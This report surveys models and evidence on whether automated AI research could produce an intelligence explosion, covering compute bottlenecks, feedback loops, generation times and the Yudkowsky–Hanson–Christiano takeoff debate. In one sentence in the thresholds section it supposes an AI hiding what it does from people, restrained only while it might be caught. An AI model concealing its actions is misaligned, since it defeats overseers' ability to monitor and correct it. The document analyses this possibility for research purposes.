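Full automation would make research labour plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. The supply of chips for experiments wouldn't grow as much. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it, so most of the new researchers could be left waiting for results. They could plan each experiment better, but only up to a point, after which progress would slow as new ideas took more and more experiments to find.

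Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on this argument. It uses an elasticity of substitution, σ, like the one for research tasks, but here σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two have equal weight today and computing power stays fixed. If research labour rises to M times today's level, the pace of progress rises to

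[½ + ½·M^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

times today's. If σ is below 1, the term with M shrinks toward zero as labour grows, which leaves a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Research labour | Pace at σ = 0.71 | Pace at σ = 0.83 | Pace at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The first column uses an estimate of σ for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which Epoch AI had applied to AI research. Other economic estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

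The pace of progress wouldn't stay at the ceiling either, because ideas keep getting harder to find. With λ = β = 1, a 5.7-fold improvement in software, or about two and a half doublings, would cancel a 5.7-fold speed-up and return the pace to today's level. This fits Epoch AI's claim that such a σ would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

The ceiling is lower still if computing power has more weight than labour. If computing power has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill use in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83.

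### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over these years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily use computing power in place of people, they should have bought far more of it per employee. A 1% fall in its relative price should raise the amount per employee by σ%.

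On this measure σ is 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. At that value, halving the relative price of computing power leads companies to use about six times as much of it per employee.

The second version of the analysis counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, instead of total computing power. Each of these experiments took more chips as models grew, so its price rose faster than wages even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power, which suggests that staff couldn't replace the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments. Growth could then accelerate only if β were negative, that is, if ideas got easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion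 by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Both versions have serious weaknesses. If total computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so reversed it. The second version has worse data because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always one-third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure that number.

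Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies a ratio of nine to one, not one to three, though the two figures may use different definitions of research. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

The first result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. The estimate drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. The second result stays near zero or below in every variant. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right because there are only 27 observations and many of the wages and chip prices are estimates.

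### Could small experiments replace large ones?

The number of experiments can grow even when computing power is fixed, because better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The forum post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* adds that the formula behind the ceiling only describes how labour and computing power combine at one moment, and leaves out how accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive over time.

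The growth equation shows how many more useful experiments better software must allow for the loop to run away. Suppose each 1% improvement in software quality allows a% more useful experiments, with a no higher than 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments, so the tool feedback strength φ equals a. The loop then runs away only if r·a is above 1. At r = 1.39, the average of the estimates from paper counts, a must be above 0.72, which means each doubling of software quality must allow at least 65% more useful experiments. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, a is zero. Better software would make the largest model and the experiments more efficient by the same factor, so the chips could run no more full-size experiments than before.

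Forethought thinks history rules out this last case. In the decade before 2025, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but there is another explanation. Much of the measured progress may come from innovations that help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests. Growing training budgets would then have sustained measured progress even as full-size experiments became scarce.

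Researchers can already use small experiments to predict how a known design will perform at larger scale, as the scaling-law forecast described earlier showed. Choosing between new designs is harder, because their ranking can change with scale. Researchers relying on small tests would have badly underrated the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with scale.

Extrapolation from smaller experiments also has to keep improving to remove the ceiling. If researchers learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth the size, the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 57, but progress would still level off.

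There are other reasons to expect a high ceiling. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by about a factor of two, but automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company became as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Longer-run studies also tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around cheap labour. Forethought thinks AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

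Chan and colleagues suggest that progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. At σ = 0.71, the formula implies that such a cut would slow progress to about a quarter of today's pace, yet its ceiling is only 5.7 times today's pace.

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. It bases this largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as stopping failed experiments early and optimising every part of the software. It thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that computing power holds back an explosion only in its later stages. Even within that range, progress with a thousand times today's labour would be only a third as fast at σ = 0.83 as at σ = 1. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance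 that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments. In its model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of METR's time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model lowers this reduction only from 50% to about 45%.

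### Better chips and more of them

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could contribute to this growth by designing better chips and building more of them.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement |
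|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and produce new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining and transport | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

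The probabilities apply only if AI has already taken over the work in question and regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

The software loop would probably start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced researchers pass it on to apprentices, and testing a chip design takes physical experiments. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

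The feedback loops that would start last, such as chip production, have the best chance of accelerating. Chip production resembles the robot economy described earlier, in which robots that build more robots can grow in number exponentially, or faster if they also improve, as long as raw materials don't run short. Software research might not sustain even exponential growth, because its r could be below 1.

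Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration if AI takes over both software and chip research, and a 90% chance if it also takes over chip production. A weak software loop might therefore only delay an explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops cause a slower explosion later. In another, software and chip research never accelerate by themselves, and growth starts gradually once robots can build the factories.

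### How weak loops can explode together

The model by Davidson and colleagues treats research as a network of sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Such a network can grow explosively even if no sector would on its own.

In an invented example with two sectors, software quality grows by 100% a year and chip quality by 30%, continuously compounded. Each sector alone would slow down, because every 1% of progress lowers its own growth rate by 0.2%. But a 1% improvement in chips raises the growth rate of software by 0.8%, since researchers can run more experiments. A 1% improvement in software raises the growth rate of chips by 0.1%, since AI helps to design them.

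| | Effect of software progress | Effect of chip progress | Net change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of software | −20% | +24% | +4% |
| Growth rate of chips | +10% | −6% | +4% |

Both growth rates start rising by 4% a year, so software's growth rate goes from 100% to about 104% in the first year. As each sector grows faster, it speeds up the other more, and both growth rates reach infinity after 25 years. If chips stopped improving, software's growth rate would instead start falling by 20% a year.

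Growth in this example is explosive because the product of the two cross-effects (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) exceeds the product of the two slowing effects (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). AI therefore doesn't have to help chip research much if better chips help software research a lot. But if AI didn't help chip research at all, chip progress would slow, and eventually software progress would too.

Cunningham and colleagues use a matrix to state the condition for explosive growth in a network of any size. Each entry is the percentage by which one sector's progress speeds up when technology in that sector or another improves by 1%. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. This eigenvalue is about 1.08 in the example. With a single sector, it equals the feedback exponent p.

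Money adds further feedback loops. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that once AI can do research, investment can buy more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a similar loop, since they use revenue from better models to buy more chips. In the two-sector example, suppose revenue from better software pays for enough chip research to double software's effect on chips, from 0.1 to 0.2. The growth rate of chips would then start rising by 14% a year instead of 4%, and the eigenvalue would be 1.2.

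Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reaches infinity within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't change this result as long as automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure is much less certain than the general condition, because it assumes that recent trends continue and that software research is fully automated. Six years would also be hard to achieve if much of the progress had to come from new chip factories, which take years to build.

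## How does the time each round takes limit the acceleration?

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds of the feedback loop shrink toward zero length. Real rounds probably can't, because training and testing an AI system always take some time. A minimum round length would prevent growth from ever reaching infinity, but software could still improve a thousandfold or more in a single year.

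### Rounds that shrink to nothing

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed an early mathematical model of the loop. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Machines that matched the whole community of human computer scientists would double that number, so the cost would halve every two years. The same budget would then buy more artificial scientists, who would cut costs even faster.

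The model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years if each year's spending is enough, at the starting price, to buy as many artificial scientists as there are human ones. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff didn't expect a real infinity, because that would require computing to keep getting cheaper, but he thought the scientific community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

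In Ord's version of the model, machines get faster instead of more numerous. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. If the times keep halving forever, they add up to four years. The table compares this with rounds that always take two years.

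| Round | Speed after the round | Finished after, if rounds halve | Finished after, if rounds stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 years minus 34 hours | 20 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4 years minus 2 minutes | 40 years |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 4 years minus 0.1 seconds | 60 years |
| All of them | infinite | 4 years | never |

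The improvements are the same in both cases, so growth becomes infinite only because the rounds get shorter. In the thirtieth round, the researchers would have an absurdly short time, about a tenth of a second, to design, build and start using a new generation of computers.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that much weaker speed-ups would also be enough. In his model, computers produce the world's knowledge. If computing power grows in proportion to that knowledge, progress is exponential. If it grows with the square of knowledge, progress reaches infinity at a finite date.

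A similar boundary appears if speed depends on the round number. Suppose the first round takes two years and the machines in round n are n² times as fast as the first ones. The rounds then take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the rounds take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on. These times also shrink toward zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite. A thousand rounds fit into the first 15 years, but there is no date by which all the rounds are finished.

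### Growth between exponential and singular

For continuous growth, an integral shows whether there is an end date. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of improvement when software quality is A, and suppose this speed is always positive. Rising by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For f(A) = k·A^p, it is finite only when p is above 1, as in the earlier solution. For f(A) = k·A·log A, the time to reach level A grows like log(log A), which rises very slowly but has no limit. Growth is then super-exponential, but A stays finite at any finite time.

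For example, suppose A starts at 10 and is initially growing at a continuously compounded rate of 69% a year, which would double it in a year. If its growth per year is k·A·log A, it reaches 10¹⁰ after almost 8 years, 10¹⁰⁰ after about 15 and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ after about 23. If the logarithm is squared and the initial growth rate stays the same, A reaches infinity after 3.3 years. Moravec (2003) found the same contrast by solving nearly identical equations in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

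Ord suggests that the A·log A case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. But duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily slow this to exponential growth or less. Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time is therefore a narrow exception in continuous models, though it is the usual result when improvements arrive in steps.

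### Why fixed steps can't reach infinity

Feedback always takes some time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each rise in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone. The howl therefore builds in steps too short to notice, and a continuous equation describes it well enough. But rounds of AI development can last months or years, and treating them as continuous can change the result completely.

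Under the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A², A grows from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If each round instead adds A² all at once, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very quickly but is still finite after every round. If rounds have a fixed length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A can't reach infinity by then.

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the improvements they bring. Growth is singular if and only if

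- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity, all the rounds finish within a finite time, and A grows past every level in that time.

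Neither condition can compensate for the other, as two extreme cases show. In the first, every round lasts three months, and successive rounds multiply software quality by 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling the multiplier each time. Software quality rises about 69-billion-fold in two years but never becomes infinite. In the second, the first round also lasts three months, but each later round takes half as long as the one before, and every round adds just ten points to a starting level of 100. Software quality becomes infinite after six months, although it is still only 330 one second earlier.

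Whether growth has an end date is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic it would be. The theorem is more useful for showing that the length of the rounds is the quantity to watch, since growth can approach infinity only if people or machines keep shortening them.

### Why doubling time can't replace generation time

Forecasters usually track doubling times, which depend on both how long a round takes and how much it improves the software. If a round of length T multiplies software quality by a factor F, the doubling time is T/log₂F. A one-second round that doubles quality has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

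The doubling time can fall toward zero while the generation time, the time each round takes, stays fixed. Suppose every round takes three months and the first four rounds multiply software quality by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, and software quality rises almost 33,000-fold in the first year. If the pattern continued, growth would remain super-exponential, but software quality would not become infinite at any finite date, because only four rounds fit into each year. A falling doubling time shows that growth is accelerating, but doesn't show whether the rounds can keep getting shorter.

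For the same reason, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% isn't a sign of a coming singularity. If the rate kept rising by ten points a month, software quality would grow about 310-fold in the first year, and the monthly rate would reach 120%. That is extremely fast, but the growth rate is finite in every month. Ord gives the continuous version of this curve as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

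The third figure is evidence against a simple hyperbola. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, so a rate that doubles in one month reaches that point a month later. After growth of 10% and then 20%, the next figure would have been infinite, but it was 30%.

### Continuous research with a delay

AI companies improve their software all the time instead of finishing one round before starting the next. Li and colleagues show that growth still doesn't have the end date predicted by the continuous model if every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the automated workforce.

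In their model, research effort at time t depends on the software that existed at an earlier time t − D, where D is the delay. The difficulty of new ideas depends on current software. With full automation and a fixed stock of computing power L, the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·(L·A(t−D))^λ·A(t)^(1−β)

Substituting B = A^β simplifies this to dB/dt = C·B(t−D)^r, where C is a constant and r = λ/β. The speed at which B grows at any moment depends only on its value a time D earlier. If the delay is three months, B's speed over the next three months depends only on its values over the past three. Those values are finite, so B will still be finite three months from now, and the same argument applies to every three months after that. B therefore never becomes infinite in a finite time, however short the fixed delay and however high r is.

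Growth is still super-exponential if r is above 1. In the long run, log A is multiplied by r every period of length D. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, log A doubles about every six months, so software that had improved a millionfold would have improved a trillionfold one doubling later.

The delay also matters much earlier. The next table uses the values from Chan and colleagues' example, with software quality assumed constant for the three months before the start.

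| Time since the start | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26-fold | 5-fold |
| 17 months | infinite | 11-fold |
| 24 months | – | about 50-fold |
| 36 months | – | about 5,000-fold |

A three-month delay therefore removes the infinity and also postpones most of the acceleration by a year or more, which would give people much longer to notice and respond. In Forethought's simulation, by contrast, allowing time to retrain each new system barely changed the results, because most of the speed-up came from the initial jump when AI replaced human researchers. A delay mainly slows the feedback that follows such a jump.

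Li and colleagues also prove that a version with randomly timed improvements has no end date. Both results assume that every improvement reaches the researchers only after the delay and that the delay never shrinks, so they don't apply if better software keeps cutting the time needed to deploy the next version.

### How long are real rounds?

The time a round takes varies greatly between parts of the loop. Ord estimates that a new way of printing chips takes decades, a better method of training models takes months, and a change to the program that directs an AI agent takes seconds. Rounds that require new chip factories take years. But the shortest rounds change the least. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own instructions might improve for a while, but would probably run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the underlying model.

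Training is probably the most important slow step in software research. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training lets a system reach a given level of capability sooner. Nobody has direct evidence of how much these methods can shorten each round.

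So far, training runs have been getting longer. Using data on 38 models, Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this trend to end around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029, because runs longer than about nine months would rarely be worthwhile. A company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips, and for very long runs this outweighs the lost training time.

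The same reasoning suggests that runs would get shorter in an explosion. For a company that wants the best possible model by a certain date and trains on a fixed budget, the ideal run length is one divided by the combined growth rate of software efficiency and hardware price-performance. If software efficiency triples each year and hardware price-performance improves by 35%, the ideal run lasts 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. If software improved ten times as fast, it would last about one month. Past growth in training time is therefore weak evidence that generation times would stay long.

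Despite the strong incentive to shorten training, Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He proposes requiring leading companies to report these times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. The reports would be useful even to someone who doesn't expect a singularity, because the delay has such a large effect on the first two years.

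### Could more researchers shorten the rounds?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even the millions of researchers automation could supply couldn't finish each round almost immediately. The standard growth equation, by contrast, implies that a large enough team could make progress at any speed.

Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers joined its staff, they couldn't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of these tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

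AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company train more models side by side, but each run gets shorter only with technical advances such as faster chips. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and combine their improvements. They can't try every possibility at once, because even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion versions to test.

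Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools that let more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. The scarcer of two things, researchers or these tools, then limits research effort. Once research is automated, three outcomes are possible:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard model still applies.
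- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This weakens the case for an explosion based on historical estimates of r. An r above 1 would no longer be enough for an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out in a model with fixed inputs. The new limit may not show up in historical data either, since Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of dividing up the work.

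AI systems would probably divide work better than people do, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. In 1985, Solomonoff expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could exchange ideas far more fully than people can by talking. Current systems fall short of this because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

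Trammell thinks automation could bring a large one-time gain. Researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit would rise afterwards. They could study this by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the useful size of a group.

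### From human speed to machine speed

If generation times have a minimum, an explosion could pass through four phases, which Ord considers plausible. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Phase | Length of each round | Growth of software quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | 12 months | Exponential, doubling every year |
| AI takes over | Falls by 25% each round, from 12 months to 1.2 | Super-exponential |
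| Full automation | Stays at 1.2 months | Exponential, doubling every 1.2 months |
| Approach to a limit | Stays at 1.2 months | Slows and levels off |

The second phase has nine rounds and lasts about 44 months. By month 48, software quality would have risen about 4,000-fold, and after another year at machine speed, about four-million-fold. A hyperbola fitted to the second phase would predict infinite quality at month 48, because it ignores the fact that the rounds had stopped getting shorter by then.

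These phases depend on the assumptions that each generation takes some minimum time and that each round multiplies software quality by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed number of points, growth at machine speed would be linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length.

The third assumption is that software quality doesn't reach its ceiling before the rounds reach their minimum length. The laws of physics might set the ceiling, but it could be much lower, for example if neural networks turned out to be a limited design or if some skills required data that nobody had. A low enough ceiling would end the explosion during the second phase, so the machine-speed exponential would never begin.

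Even without acceleration, the third phase would be drastic, because each year in the example brings a thousandfold improvement that would have taken human researchers a decade.

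## When would progress jump instead of climbing smoothly?

A feedback loop makes progress faster but doesn't by itself make it jump. A jump requires one step worth many years of earlier progress, such as finding a missing insight or crossing a threshold beyond which a technology suddenly becomes useful. Such steps are rare in the history of technology. Smooth progress can also look like a jump to people who don't check on it often enough, and AI is already moving fast enough for this to cause confusion.

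### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

The level of a technology can jump, skipping the levels in between. The growth rate can jump while the level stays continuous, as in Hanson's switches between growth modes. Or the curve can be smooth but too steep for the people watching it to keep up.

Suppose two technologies improve by 20% a year. The first makes one large jump just before the end of year 3, then returns to its old pace. The second speeds up at the end of year 2 and from then on makes ten years' worth of progress at the old pace every year.

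| Time | One jump in level | Ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Year 2 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 months later | 151 | 227 |
| 6 months later | 158 | 358 |
| 9 months later | 165 | 565 |
| Year 3 | 892 | 892 |
| Year 4 | 1,070 | 5,520 |

Someone who checks once a year sees 144 and then 892 in both cases, and would reasonably report a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress. Someone who checks every quarter can tell the two cases apart immediately, because a steep curve gives some warning if measured often enough and a jump in level gives none. The yearly observer has to wait until year 4 to find out whether the old pace has returned.

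Debates about AI "takeoff", its rise from a small influence to an overwhelming one, often mix up these meanings with calendar time, though a takeoff of a few days could still be continuous. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

### Bostrom's formula

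Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of a takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and AI put into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If AI does all the research, optimization power grows in proportion to software quality A, and the shape of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes.

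| Recalcitrance as A rises | Resulting growth |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to A | Linear |
| Rises with the square root of A | Quadratic, so slower than exponential |
| Stays constant | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion to 1/A | Hyperbolic, with p = 2 |
| Drops to a tenth at some level and stays there | Exponential, with a tenfold jump in the growth rate |
| Is almost zero between two levels | Practically a jump from one level to the other |

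Even with constant recalcitrance, ideas get harder to find, because it corresponds to β = 1 in Jones's equation.

Only the last row gives a jump in level, and it requires a period when improvement takes almost no effort. Bostrom thought this could happen if programmers took a long time to find one key insight while everything else kept improving. A sudden increase in optimization power speeds up improvement, but the improvement still takes time.

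### Thresholds

Yudkowsky has argued for an abrupt takeoff since at least 2008. The central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much an AI gains by reinvesting its own intelligence. Yudkowsky introduces it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While k was below 1, pulling the control rod out a little raised the number of neutrons to a new steady level. At k = 1.0006, the number kept doubling every two minutes instead of levelling off, until the team shut the reactor down.

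The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 even without them, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration, not an argument by analogy, and it supports a jump in level less than it seems to, because the number of neutrons never skipped a value. Crossing the threshold changed the kind of growth. Raising k by another 0.6% would have made the doubling time 1,200 times shorter, because prompt neutrons complete each round so quickly. A small improvement can therefore set off growth too steep to follow, but only if the rounds are very short. Yudkowsky's explosive scenario assumes short rounds, because the AI could rewrite its own software or take over more computers without waiting for new chip factories. Rounds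 that include a training run of several months don't fit that assumption.

Smooth technical progress can also have an abrupt effect when it crosses a different kind of threshold, the point where a system becomes good enough for some purpose. Commenting in 2021 on Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the first AlphaFold was not. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, but one that was certain of hiding everything might not.

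This is true of individual uses, but the feedback loop depends on how much AI contributes to research as a whole. Research consists of many tasks that become automatable at different times, so AI's total contribution rises much more smoothly than its contribution to any one task, unless a single ability makes most of the tasks automatable.

### A missing insight

Yudkowsky thinks such an ability exists, because something like it seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls the "brain tech", but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Humans can't have evolved separately for chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. A fairly small change to the brain must have made all these fields possible at once, and AI researchers might find a similar change by accident.

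Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so that ability could leap as a side effect of something else. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful and would exploit even a partial version of such an ability. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that progress in engineering will be smooth. The human case shows that a leap is possible, but it is very weak evidence about how likely one is, because it is a single event in a process that selected for different things than AI companies do.

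Hanson made a broader objection in 2008, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The two argued over an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson compared it with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could form such a loop. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

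Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. In this report's terms, Engelbart's tools had a low feedback strength φ, because people with better text editing still had to do nearly all the thinking. That explains why Engelbart's loop was weak, but leaves Hanson's point about the number of insights unanswered. Automated researchers could quickly find thousands of small insights, which would make progress fast without any large step.

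So far, language models fit Hanson's view better. METR's time horizon rose in moderate steps, from a few minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. A new design could still cause a jump. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in Go even though it added only a little to existing AI technology.

### A loop that closes all at once

AI's contribution to research can grow gradually. This counts against another argument for a jump, which holds that the feedback loop hardly exists until AI can do research by itself and then starts at full strength. If human and AI work simply add up, and AI work starts at 1% of human work and doubles every six months, AI takes more than three years to catch up with human work. Total research effort is then only twice what people supply alone, and it doesn't jump when AI takes the lead.

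Progress can jump when AI automates the last few human tasks, if other tasks can't easily substitute for them. Suppose AI systems can do 99% of research tasks and supply a thousand times as much work as the human staff. If researchers can substitute between tasks fairly well (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5), research effort is 926 times its original level, and automating the last 1% of tasks adds only another 8%. If the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), research effort is stuck at 100 times its original level until the last 1% is automated, which multiplies it by ten.

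Even in the second case, only the pace of progress jumps, as it does at the start of Forethought's simulation. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes a similar distinction in the older debate. It argues that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments are good reasons to expect a fast takeoff, but that people were right to become less confident in a discontinuous one.

### Christiano's case for continuity

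Christiano's 2018 essay argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If both are true, AI that makes the world economy grow by 50% a year should appear before AI that doubles it in a year, and Christiano expected it to appear years earlier. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since a worse AI would also improve itself, only more slowly. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception.

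Yudkowsky mostly disputes the second premise. He argues that an AI built with 19 of 20 critical insights wouldn't necessarily have 95% of the final system's ability, let alone 95% of its effect. Similarly, no earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from spreading through the economy, so growth would stay at around 5% a year until a far more powerful system arrived.

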